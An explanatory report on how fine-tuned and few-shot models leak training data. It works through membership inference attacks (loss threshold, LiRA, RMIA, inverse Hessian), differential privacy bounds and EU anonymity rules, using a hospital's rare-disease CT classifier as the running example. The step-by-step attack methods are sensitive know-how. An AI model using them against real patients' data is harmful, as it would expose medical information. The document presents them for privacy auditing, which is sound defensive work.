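# Privacy risks in few-shot and transfer learning: how adapted models leak their training data, and how to test and protect them

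## Learning from few examples and the ways a model can leak them

Transfer learning means reusing a pretrained model, a machine-learning model already trained on a large general dataset, for a new and usually narrower task. In few-shot learning, the new task has only a handful of labelled examples. The two are used together because a model that has already learned edges, textures and shapes from millions of photographs needs far fewer medical scans to learn a diagnosis than a model trained from scratch. But the few examples are often medical records, faces or private messages. Once other people can query or download the adapted model, they may be able to work out who was in the small dataset and what the records contained.

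*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes medical datasets as often small and imbalanced, and expert labelling as costly. A hospital might want software to tell five rare lung diseases apart on CT scans, but have only ten scans of each disease, every one from a different patient. Researchers call the number of labelled examples per class the number of shots, S. Here S = 10, and the whole training set is fifty scans.

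### Adapting the model

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the head, a single final layer, turns the features into a probability for each diagnosis. The hospital needs the least computation if it leaves the backbone unchanged and trains only the head. ResNet-50, a common backbone, has about 23.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and produces 2,048 features. A head for five diseases therefore needs 5 × 2,048 weights and five offsets, or 10,245 parameters.

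The drawback of head-only training is that it leaves the features unchanged. It cannot realign them to a new kind of image, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) points out, and rare-disease detection often needs more. The loss in accuracy depends on how much the new images differ from the ones the features were learned from, and CT scans don't look much like everyday photographs. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, head-only training came within about 1% of the accuracy of training the whole model. On SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, it lost more than half the accuracy.

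Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained values and updates every parameter, including the head. This lets the backbone adapt to grey cross-sections of lungs, but updating 23.5 million parameters on only fifty scans can also damage features learned from a huge dataset.

As a compromise, the hospital can use adapters, training the head plus a small set of extra or selected parameters and keeping the rest of the backbone fixed. A FiLM adapter multiplies a signal a inside the backbone by one trainable number and adds another, giving γa + β. Tobaben and colleagues count 11,648 of these trainable numbers in ResNet-50, under 0.05% of the backbone. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it holds about a million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 16,384 in total.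 *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (2026) gives the usual medical reason for choosing such methods, that expertly labelled data are scarce.

Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies, 473 of them with controlled comparisons, and found no consistent ranking among frozen, parameter-efficient, partial and full updating. The amount of data affects which method works best, though the effect may not carry over from one task to another. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) discusses a benchmark on the skin-lesion collection HAM10000 in which LoRA overtook full fine-tuning once the available data fell to about 80%, and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms in the backbone, was superior only below 20%.

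Meta-learning prepares a model for tasks of this size. The developer draws many small practice tasks from a large collection of scans showing other, more common diagnoses. Each task has a few diagnoses, a few labelled scans of each (the support set) and some further scans to test on (the query set). After each task, the developer adjusts the model so that learning from the support set would have led to better answers on the query set. The practice diagnoses must not include any of the hospital's own. *Membership Inference Attacks Fueled by Few-Short Learning to Detect Privacy Leakage* (Jiménez-López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard notation, "N-way K-shot", which makes the hospital's problem a 5-way 10-shot task. Both the fifty patients in the hospital's support set and everyone in the practice collection now face a privacy risk.

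With a large language model, or one that accepts images as well as text, the hospital could use in-context learning instead of training. It would put the labelled examples in the prompt, before the new case, and change no parameters. The patients' data would then be in the model's input, in readable form, every time it runs. The data are easier to remove from a prompt than from trained parameters, because the hospital can delete the prompt, but until it does, a user may be able to get the model to repeat them.

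### Why scarcity invites leakage

Even the smallest of these adaptations fits thousands of parameters to only fifty scans. Barring coincidences, flat boundaries can separate fifty points in 2,048 dimensions into any groups, so the head alone can fit the label of every training scan, even if one is wrong. Tobaben and colleagues found that, without privacy protection, models with enough capacity reached close to 100% accuracy on their training images at every number of shots, but were much less accurate on new images when shots were few.

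An attacker can exploit that gap. If the model returns "disease C, 99%" for scans from its training set and "disease C, 70%" for similar scans from elsewhere, the attacker can tell the two groups apart by the percentage alone.

The other reason is that each patient's scan has a larger share in the model when there are fewer examples. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified classifier that stores, for each class, the average of its S training examples, m̂ = (x₁ + … + x_S)/S. It scores a new example x by its similarity to that average, measured by the inner product ⟨x, m̂⟩. If x is one of the S examples, the score includes the term ⟨x, x⟩/S, which is the example's similarity to itself divided by S. With ten scans per disease, that term is a tenth of the scan's similarity to itself.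 With a thousand, it is a thousandth, and ordinary variation between scans mostly hides it. A real head learns its weights by reducing error instead of averaging, so a scan's share will not be exactly 1/S, and an unusual scan may have a much larger one.

However, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues cite Feldman and Zhang's finding that networks memorise much less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, presumably because the general knowledge is already in place. They also cite several earlier studies in which smaller datasets and smaller classes leaked more. Pretraining helps, but the hospital is using it because it has so few scans, and small datasets tend to leak more.

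### Five kinds of leak

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. The harm it can do depends on what people had to have in common to be included in that data. Suppose an insurer has a patient's scan but not the diagnosis, and everyone in the hospital's training set has one of five rare lung diseases. If the insurer can establish that the scan was in the set, it learns that the patient has one of those diseases. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten et al., 2026) gives the real example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether a cancer treatment will work, where everyone in the training data has cancer. The paper adds that membership in a dataset drawn from the general population may be harmless.

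An insurer who already holds a patient's scan cannot establish that the patient is ill by running it through the hospital's model, because a five-way classifier returns one of the five diseases for any image, even a healthy person's. The attacker also does not always need the whole record. Knolle and colleagues used electrocardiograms and emergency-department records, and gave the attacker only one of the twelve signals in a heart trace, or only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attacks were generally less successful, but some patients remained highly exposed.

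A reconstruction attacker doesn't need a copy of the record beforehand. The attacker recovers an approximation of a training scan from the model, along with whatever the scan shows, perhaps a tumour or an old injury unrelated to the five diseases. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes reconstruction from model inversion, which produces a typical image of a class rather than any particular person's image. If the hospital had fine-tuned a language model on its radiology reports, the corresponding attack would be extraction, which means getting the model to output a sentence from one of the reports.

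Suppose the hospital's model takes a short form with age, sex and HIV status as well as images. An attacker who has a patient's whole record except the HIV status can submit it once with each answer and see which one makes the model more confident. This is attribute inference, and it could disclose something the patient told only a doctor. Raw success rates can greatly overstate how much the attacker learns from the model. If 95% of patients are HIV-negative, answering "negative" every time is right 95% of the time without the model. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, therefore recommend measuring the attacker's advantage as (p − G)/(1 − G), where p is the attacker's success rate and G is the success rate of someone with only prior knowledge. An attacker who reaches 97% here has an advantage of 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.

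Property inference tries to infer facts about the dataset as a whole, such as what share of the hospital's patients smoke or come from one district. The harm usually falls on a group or on the institution. In a dataset of fifty, it can also come close to exposing individuals, since a property like "all ten patients with disease C worked at the same plant" reveals something about each of those ten people.

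Re-identification links an unnamed record to a particular person. The hospital will surely have removed the names, but Knolle and colleagues note growing recognition that replacing names with codes does not by itself prevent re-identification in large, detailed datasets. If a reconstructed scan matches a named one in another clinic's archive, the match links that patient to the reconstructed scan and to every diagnosis stored with it.

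One kind of leak can help an attacker exploit another. For instance, attackers who extract text from a model use membership tests to separate real training records from plausible inventions. But protecting a model against one kind of leak does not always protect it against another. Salem and colleagues compared membership inference, attribute inference, property inference, reconstruction, and the guessing game behind differential privacy (a formal guarantee, defined below). For every ordered pair, they either proved that protection against the first implies protection against the second or constructed a counterexample, and they found counterexamples for some pairs.

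### Measuring an attack

A membership inference attack usually gives each record a score, and the attacker guesses that every record scoring above a threshold is a member, meaning it was in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

An accusation is reliable only if the FPR is very low. Suppose an attacker searches 100,000 scans from a regional archive for the hospital's fifty. At an FPR of 1%, the attack wrongly accuses about 1,000 people, so even if it also catches all fifty members, only about one accusation in twenty is right. Lowering the FPR to 0.001% reduces the number of people wrongly accused to about one.

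AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is more familiar. Both are averages and can be badly misleading here.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses two imaginary attacks to show that equally accurate attacks can differ in how reliably they identify members. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about anyone. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, A is right about all twenty people in its known group, ten on each side, and half of the other 19,980, which makes 10,010 correct verdicts. B also gets 10,010. But A can identify ten members with no false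 positives, while B can't identify anyone with confidence. If one false positive is allowed, A finds about eleven members and B finds about one. AUC misses this difference too. The paper puts A's AUC at about 51%, which looks like a slip because the arithmetic gives about 50.1%, but the lower figure strengthens the argument.

A real attack can do better than guessing on average yet fail to identify members reliably. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and tested a simple attack that labels a picture as a member if the model's error on it is small. The attack was 60% accurate overall and good at recognising non-members. Among the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be members, however, only 48% were, and its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%. Knolle and colleagues found the more dangerous pattern in medical data, where overall results were close to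 guessing but attacks were nearly certain to succeed against a few patients.

TPR at a low, fixed FPR has since become the usual main metric. *LeakBoost* (2026), which proposes a new attack, reports it first and treats AUC as a supplement. The metric is harder for a small hospital to use because, as Jiménez-López and colleagues point out, the lowest FPR one can measure depends on how many records one has to test with. With fifty non-members and one model, a single false positive already makes the FPR 2%. Testers get round this by training many models and pooling the results, which takes more computing.

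### Differential privacy and the limit it sets

A measured TPR describes one attack, and somebody may publish a better one next month. Differential privacy limits every attack at once, including those nobody has thought of. It is a property of the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set O of possible outputs,

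P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

Here, two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing one privacy unit turns one into the other. That unit might be one scan or everything one patient contributed. If ε and δ are both zero, the model cannot depend on the data at all, and larger values allow it to depend more.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let D contain the patient's scan and D′ lack it, and let O be the set of trained models that would lead the attacker to say "member". Then P(M(D) ∈ O) is the attacker's true positive rate for that patient and P(M(D′) ∈ O) the false positive rate, so

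TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR can be at most 0.273%. Blind guessing achieves 0.1%, so even the best possible attacker does less than three times as well as guessing. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8 the right-hand side is nearly 3, which doesn't limit the TPR because a probability can't exceed 1. A companion inequality in Kairouz and colleagues' theorem still applies, but it only caps the TPR at about 99.97%. An actual attack may do far worse, but the guarantee no longer rules out a TPR that high.

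When a dataset is small, the hospital should set δ far below the common limit of 1 divided by the number of records. For fifty scans that limit is 0.02, but a procedure that published each scan with probability 2% would satisfy the definition at δ = 0.02 and publish one patient's scan on average. If any patient contributed several scans, the hospital should also apply the guarantee to each patient rather than each scan. With δ at zero, a guarantee of ε for one scan weakens to 3ε for a patient with three. Knolle and colleagues saw this effect at ε = 1, where attacks on some patients with several records exceeded the limit for a single record.

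Differential privacy offers little protection against property inference. Adding or removing one patient hardly changes the share of smokers among all patients, so a model can satisfy the definition and still reveal that share. NIST reports several studies in which differential privacy failed to prevent property inference.

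## Deciding which attacker to test against and what standard to meet

Differential privacy limits every attacker, but a test measures only how well the attacker imitated by the tester does. If the hospital tests against someone who sees only the predicted disease, and then publishes the model's weights, a good result is almost no evidence that the published model is private. Before testing, the hospital has to settle what the attacker can see and already knows, whether to protect scans or patients, and which dataset it is worried about. It also needs to know what a regulator would accept.

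### What the attacker can see

The most restricted attacker sees only the predicted label. One label, such as "disease C", doesn't reveal much, but the attacker can gradually add noise to the scan until the label changes. Scans from the training set tend to need more noise. Hiding the percentages therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

A score-based attacker sees the percentages too. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) focus on this kind of attack in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* because they consider it the most powerful practical kind. A hospital that keeps the model on its own server can choose how much of the score to return, limit the number of queries, and log them.

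A white-box attacker has the model's weights, and a hospital that publishes an adapter file gives them to everyone and can't recall the file afterwards. If the backbone is a public ResNet-50, the file needs to contain only the 11,648 FiLM parameters and the 10,245 parameters of the head, which total less than 90 kilobytes. Anyone can combine the file with the backbone and query the resulting model as often as they like, with unrounded scores and no log.

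An attacker who has the model's weights can also run every label-only and score-based attack. A hospital that plans to publish its model's weights should therefore test with score-based attacks as well as attacks that use the weights directly.

### What the attacker knows

Bai and colleagues compared eight membership attacks and set out what each one assumes. All eight need data resembling the training data. The table groups them by what else they need.

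| Attacks | Architecture and training settings | Weights | Every other training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS, Attack-P, QMIA | No | No | No |
| LiRA, RMIA, ML-Leaks, Trajectory-MIA | Yes | No | No |
| Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attacks in the top row compare the model's behaviour on a scan with its behaviour on scans known to be non-members. An insurer could run them with lung scans from any similar clinic. The attacks in the middle row use the training recipe to build shadow models, which imitate the target. Researchers usually assume the attacker knows the recipe, which is realistic when a hospital has described its method in a journal article. Bai and colleagues found that no single attack captured all the risk, so testing with only one attack from the table is not enough.

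IHA assumes an attacker who holds the weights and the whole training set except the record in question. That much knowledge can be decisive. Take the simplified classifier that stores the average m̂ of its ten examples of a disease. An attacker who has m̂ and nine of the examples can compute the tenth exactly:

x₁₀ = 10m̂ − (x₁ + … + x₉).

If the published file is a trained head rather than an average, and its training involved no randomness, the attacker can train a head on the forty-nine known scans plus the candidate and check whether it matches. Barring coincidences, this determines membership without error, and using more shots doesn't prevent it.

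An ordinary release with no randomness in its training will therefore fail against this attacker, and no test is needed to show it. The all-but-one attacker is useful for checking a differential privacy guarantee, which has to hold even when the attacker knows every other record. It is less useful for judging what a stranger could do with the file, unless someone actually holds the other records. That could happen if several clinics pooled their scans and one of them contributed a single patient.

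### Scans or patients

The hospital's fifty scans came from fifty patients, so removing one scan removes one patient. Suppose instead that one patient had supplied eight of the ten scans of disease C. A record-level test compares models trained with and without one of those eight scans. The other seven stay in both training sets and show the same lungs, so the two models may be almost alike, and each scan would then seem hard to detect. But the insurer wants to know about the patient, and removing her means removing all eight scans, or four-fifths of the examples of her disease.

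An attacker who has all eight scans can also combine their scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for non-members and on 1 for members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR for a single scan is 1.8%. If the attacker averages eight scores with independent errors, the distance between the two curves grows to √8, or about 2.8, standard deviations and the TPR rises to about 40%. Errors on scans of the same lungs are probably correlated, though. With a correlation of 0.5, the TPR is about 4%, still about twice that for a single scan.

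A differential privacy guarantee that covers single scans is also weaker for this patient. With ε = 0.5 per scan, δ = 0 and an FPR of 0.1%, the cap on the TPR rises from 0.16% for one scan to 5.5% for all eight.

When a dataset contains several scans of the same patient, the tester should either put all of them in the training set or leave them all out. Otherwise some of the non-member scans will come from patients whose other scans were used in training. Choosing how to group private messages is harder, because a message can expose its sender, its recipient or somebody it mentions.

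### Which dataset is at stake

Testers usually start with the small adaptation set, here the fifty scans. Bai and colleagues note that models may also memorise patterns from their pretraining data. If anyone can already download the backbone, the hospital's adapter file probably adds little to the risk for people in the pretraining data. But if another hospital built the backbone from its own patients' scans and never released it, publishing a fully fine-tuned copy would expose those patients for the first time.

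For a meta-learned model, the test must also cover the patients in the practice collection. One patient may have appeared in many practice tasks, sometimes in the support set and sometimes in the query set, so the unit must include all of those appearances. The non-members in the test must come from outside the whole collection.

With in-context learning, the relevant attacker is a user of the model. The tester can run the same model with and without a patient's example in the prompt and compare the answers, which requires no training.

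A privacy result for one dataset does not apply to the others. If the hospital applies differential privacy while training on its fifty scans, the guarantee covers those fifty patients but not anyone in the pretraining data. The datasets can also overlap, so a scan that the hospital left out of its fifty is not a true non-member if the backbone's developer already trained on it.

### When European regulators would treat a model as anonymous

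The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. The scans are plainly personal data, but it's less obvious whether the 21,893 numbers the hospital derived from them are too.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose job is to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at the request of the Irish data protection authority. The opinion rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and asks national authorities to decide case by case. Some models can't count as anonymous at all, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic that voice.

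For other models, the EDPB sets a test with two parts. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so showing that an attack does no better than guessing on average would not be enough to clear a model that exposes one patient. The Board names membership inference as one way to infer information from a model. It doesn't put a number on "insignificant".

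Authorities must consider all the means that the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on how unusual the records are, who can access the model, what other information those people could obtain, the cost and time involved, and the technology available. The Board accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one. But it wants the assessment to cover direct access to the model and unintended disclosure, so a hospital can't rely entirely on hiding the scores, because someone who steals the model file can compute them.

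The evidence includes how the developer chose and reduced the data, whether the training method limited overfitting or used a technique such as differential privacy, and which attacks the developer has run. No single element is sufficient. The attacks the Board lists are attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction, and it warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

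The Board also wants documentation, ideally including the ratio of training data to parameters and an analysis of its effect. The hospital's ratio would look poor even with head-only training, which has about 205 trainable parameters per scan. FiLM with a head has 438, and full fine-tuning has about 470,000. The ratio doesn't measure leakage, but the hospital would have to explain it. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the hospital has failed its legal duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no attack has succeeded.

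A model that fails the anonymity test may still be legal to release, but the GDPR applies to it and the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it. The GDPR also generally prohibits processing health data, with limited exceptions. The Opinion mentions this prohibition but does not analyse it.

The EU nearly changed the definition of personal data used here. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the same dataset could then be personal data for one organisation and not for another. For example, an adapter file could count as personal data for an insurer that has scans to compare, but not for a software company that has none.

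The EU has not adopted the change. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition and added an amendment on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. For now, a tester should use the existing definition and the Board's Opinion.

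### Evaluating a claim of differential privacy

A hospital that buys privacy software, or downloads a model somebody else has protected, has to judge the supplier's claim. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, to help with this (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database, and says the lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well.

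Near and colleagues arrange the factors to check in a "differential privacy pyramid". They also describe "privacy hazards", common mistakes in turning the mathematics into software. Slides NIST published on the earlier draft include two hazards that matter to a small hospital. Noise affects small groups more, which could worsen diagnoses of the rarest diseases. Differential privacy also doesn't necessarily protect stored data, so the original fifty scans still need ordinary security.

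A supplier who advertises only "ε = 1" leaves out most of what the hospital needs to know. The hospital should also ask for δ, which dataset the guarantee covers, and whether it applies per scan or per patient, since ε = 1 per scan gives little protection to a patient with eight scans.

### A specification for the hospital

Suppose the hospital wants to publish its FiLM adapter and head so that other clinics can use them with the public ResNet-50. A reasonable specification for the membership test would be:

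| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | The published file and the public backbone |
| Attacker's knowledge | The training recipe, similar scans from elsewhere and a copy of the candidate's scan, but not the other forty-nine training scans |
| Privacy unit | One patient, including any follow-up scans added later |
| Data | The fifty patients in the adaptation set |
| Measure | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for all patients together, and at 1% for each patient separately |
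| Threshold | At most 0.27% for all patients together, and at most 2.7% for each of the fifty |

The two false positive rates (FPRs) depend on how many non-member scores the hospital can collect. Say partner clinics lend it scans of fifty more patients, ten with each disease, for testing only. It trains 1,000 models, each on a random fifty of the hundred patients, keeping ten per disease so that the test models match the real one. Each model gives fifty non-member scores, which makes 50,000 in all, so an FPR of 0.1% allows fifty false positives. But any one patient is a non-member in only about 500 models. For a single patient, an FPR of 0.1% would allow half a false positive, so the hospital has to use 1%, which allows five. Even then each patient's result will be rough, and the hospital should train more models for anyone near the limit.

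The Board gives no number for the threshold, so the hospital must choose one and defend it. The limits here cap the true positive rate (TPR) at e¹ times the false positive rate (FPR), the most that a guarantee of ε = 1 would allow with δ at zero. When the attacker searches 100,000 archived scans for the fifty members, each scan starts with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a member. If the TPR is 0.27% at an FPR of 0.1%, a scan that the attack picks out has about a 1 in 740 chance of being a member. With a TPR of 10% at the same FPR, the chance would be 1 in 21.

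The hospital should write the limits down before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to report whichever false positive rate the model passes at. A pass would not prove that the model satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1, because a stronger attack might still exceed the limits. It also would not show that the model resists the other attacks on the Board's list. Since the hospital is publishing weights, it should at least test for reconstruction.

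## Testing whether a record was in the training data

The hospital has a specification for its membership test but has not chosen an attack. The attacks that use the least compute need one query per scan, while stronger ones need dozens or hundreds of extra models. All of them rely on signs that the model fits a scan better than it would have without training on it.

### The loss threshold

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. At p = 98% the loss is 0.02, and at 60% it is 0.51. The simplest attack guesses that any scan with a loss below some threshold was in the training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) introduced this attack and showed that overfitting is enough to make popular learning algorithms vulnerable to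 membership inference.

This attack is weak because it uses one threshold for every record. Suppose a model gives a typical scan of disease A 97% confidence whether or not the hospital trained on it, but gives an unusual scan 60% without training on it and 95% with it. With a threshold of 96%, the attack labels the typical scan as a training record either way and misses the unusual one, even though the model's confidence in the unusual scan reveals whether it was used. On the CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, Carlini and colleagues found the loss attack no better than guessing at any FPR below 20%.

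### LiRA

Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, to judge each record against its own history. For one scan, the tester:

1. draws many training sets at random from similar data, putting the scan in half of them;
2. trains a shadow model on each set, using the target's training recipe;
3. gets each shadow model's probability p for the scan's correct label and converts it to a score, log(p/(1 − p));
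4. fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the scan, and another to the scores from models trained without it;
5. computes the target model's score for the scan and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but the conversion in step 3 produces scores that are roughly normally distributed. A tester then has to estimate only a mean and a variance, which takes fairly few models. Carlini and colleagues used 400 times fewer models to match an earlier attack that did not assume a normal distribution.

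Here is an invented example. The shadow models trained with a scan have a mean score of 4 (p is about 98.2%), and those trained without it have a mean of 2 (about 88.1%). The standard deviation is 1 in both groups. The target model's score is 4.5, or 98.9%. The likelihood ratio is

exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20.

The score is therefore about twenty times as likely if the hospital trained on the scan as if it didn't. The probability of membership also depends on how likely membership was before the test. If the odds were even, the score raises the probability to about 95%. If the insurer picked the scan from the regional archive, where 1 scan in 2,000 is a member, the probability rises only to about 1 in 100.

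To hold the FPR at 1%, the tester sets the threshold at 4.33, the score that only 1% of the non-member curve exceeds. About 37% of the member curve lies above that threshold, so the TPR is 37%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 5.09 and the TPR falls to 14%. The record with the observed score of 4.5 would count as a member under the first threshold but not the second.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has a higher TPR at a given FPR than one that classifies a record as training data whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold. The lemma assumes that the tester knows the true distributions of trained models. LiRA reduces each model to a single score and approximates the distributions of that score, so a stronger attack could still exist.

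The tester doesn't need new shadow models for every scan, because a random half of them will have trained on each scan. Using LiRA with 256 shadow models, Carlini and colleagues reached a TPR of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, where the loss attack identified no members. They reached 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. LiRA worked just as well when the shadow models' data had no overlap with the target's, so an insurer with scans from another clinic could run it.

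### RMIA

LiRA compares a scan only with itself, across different models. RMIA, the robust membership inference attack of Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, also compares it with other people's scans. For a scan x, the tester computes

r(x) = (target model's probability for the correct label) / (average probability across the shadow models).

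The tester then computes the same ratio for many scans z outside the training set. The RMIA score is the share of those scans for which r(x)/r(z) is at least γ, a threshold the tester sets at 1 or more.

Suppose the target model gives the candidate scan's diagnosis a probability of 98.9% and the shadow models give it 93% on average, so r(x) is about 1.06. If 97% of the outside scans have a ratio no higher than that, the candidate's RMIA score at γ = 1 is 0.97. At this setting the expected FPR is 1 minus the threshold, so a tester who wants an FPR of 1% sets the threshold at 0.99 and does not classify this scan as a training record.

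RMIA works with very few shadow models because it uses them to estimate only an average, not a variance. In tests by Zarifzadeh and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with a single shadow model, RMIA identified about ten times as many members as LiRA when neither attack was allowed any false positives.

### The inverse Hessian attack

LiRA and RMIA use only a model's outputs, but its weights may contain further evidence of membership. A 2019 proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues appeared to rule this out, which would mean that publishing the weights helps an attacker only by allowing unlimited queries. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) point out in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the proof assumes the probability of ending up with particular weights depends only on the training loss. That isn't true of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes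 the weights in steps computed from small batches of examples.

Their inverse Hessian attack (IHA) estimates where training would have settled with the record and where it would have settled without it. Leaving out regularisation and a term for the record's own loss, the evidence for membership is proportional to

‖w − w₀‖² − ‖w − w₁‖²,

where w is the published set of weights, w₀ is the estimated endpoint without the record and w₁ is the endpoint with it. The expression is positive when the published weights lie closer to w₁.

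The attack requires every other training record because the attacker estimates w₀ from the gradient of the loss on those records, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker multiplies this gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves.

The Hessian has one row and one column per trainable parameter. It has about 105 million entries for the hospital's 10,245-parameter head and about 550 trillion for all of ResNet-50. Implementations therefore approximate the product instead of computing the inverse. Bai and colleagues still found that the attack required too much computation to repeat across many models.

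IHA also assumes that removing one record leaves the curvature and the lowest achievable loss about the same. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold when the dataset is large enough and the record is not an outlier. The assumption fits a small hospital badly, because removing one of ten scans of a rare disease could easily change both the curvature and the loss.

### How the attacks compare on fine-tuned models

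Most tests of these attacks used models trained from scratch. Bai and colleagues compared the attacks on transfer learning, using a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of photographs. They trained only the head, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of tissue images. They repeated each experiment ten times, each time with fresh data and one target model, and used 64 shadow models each for LiRA and RMIA. The table shows the median TPR at an FPR of 1%, where guessing would score 1%. Attack-P is a version of the loss threshold that sets the cut-off from known non-members, and QMIA predicts a separate cut-off for each image.

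| Dataset | Shots | LiRA | RMIA | QMIA | Attack-P | IHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 97% | 99% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 | 42% | 34% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 12% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| PatchCamelyon | 256 | 10% | 6% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| PatchCamelyon | 65,536 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

LiRA performed best in most settings. RMIA was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 at 8 shots. At an FPR of 0.1%, its true positive rate there was 92% and LiRA's was 84%, though LiRA's results varied a lot between repeats. Zarifzadeh and colleagues had reported that RMIA beat LiRA throughout, but Bai and colleagues found that RMIA was sensitive to γ in few-shot transfer learning. Only γ = 2 gave consistent results across numbers of shots.

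IHA on PatchCamelyon is the exception at high shots. With 65,536 images per class, IHA still found 4% of members, while LiRA did no better than guessing. IHA's results were noisy, with a spread between repeats as large as the median. It also uses far more information than LiRA, because it assumes an attacker who already holds nearly all the data. Even so, such an attacker could learn something from a model that looks safe under LiRA.

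With ten scans per disease, the hospital is near the top of the table, so it should expect substantial leakage unless its own test shows otherwise. The 97% figure doesn't predict the hospital's result, because CIFAR-100 doesn't consist of lung scans and has twenty times as many classes.

Bai and colleagues also compared head-only training, FiLM and full fine-tuning on a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning was the most vulnerable to LiRA. At 64 shots and an FPR of 1%, the attack's TPR was 22% for head-only training, 26% for FiLM and 72% for full fine-tuning. At 1,024 shots, the figures were 5%, 6% and 14%. For full fine-tuning, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that the choice of method makes little difference to the strongest attacks. Head-only training and FiLM look similar at both sizes, so a hospital that prefers FiLM for its accuracy would probably add little risk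 by using it.

### What a test costs and how to make it cheaper

The main cost of LiRA is training the shadow models. Bai and colleagues varied their number on CIFAR-10 at 64 shots, again with head-only training:

| Shadow models | LiRA, TPR at 1% FPR | RMIA, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 18% | 11% |
| 64 | 24% | 12% |
| 256 | 28% | 10% |

With four shadow models, LiRA has to estimate each standard deviation from about two scores, and it nearly fails. RMIA gains nothing from more models, so it is the better choice for a tester who can train only a few. Bai and colleagues recommend 64 shadow models as a good compromise.

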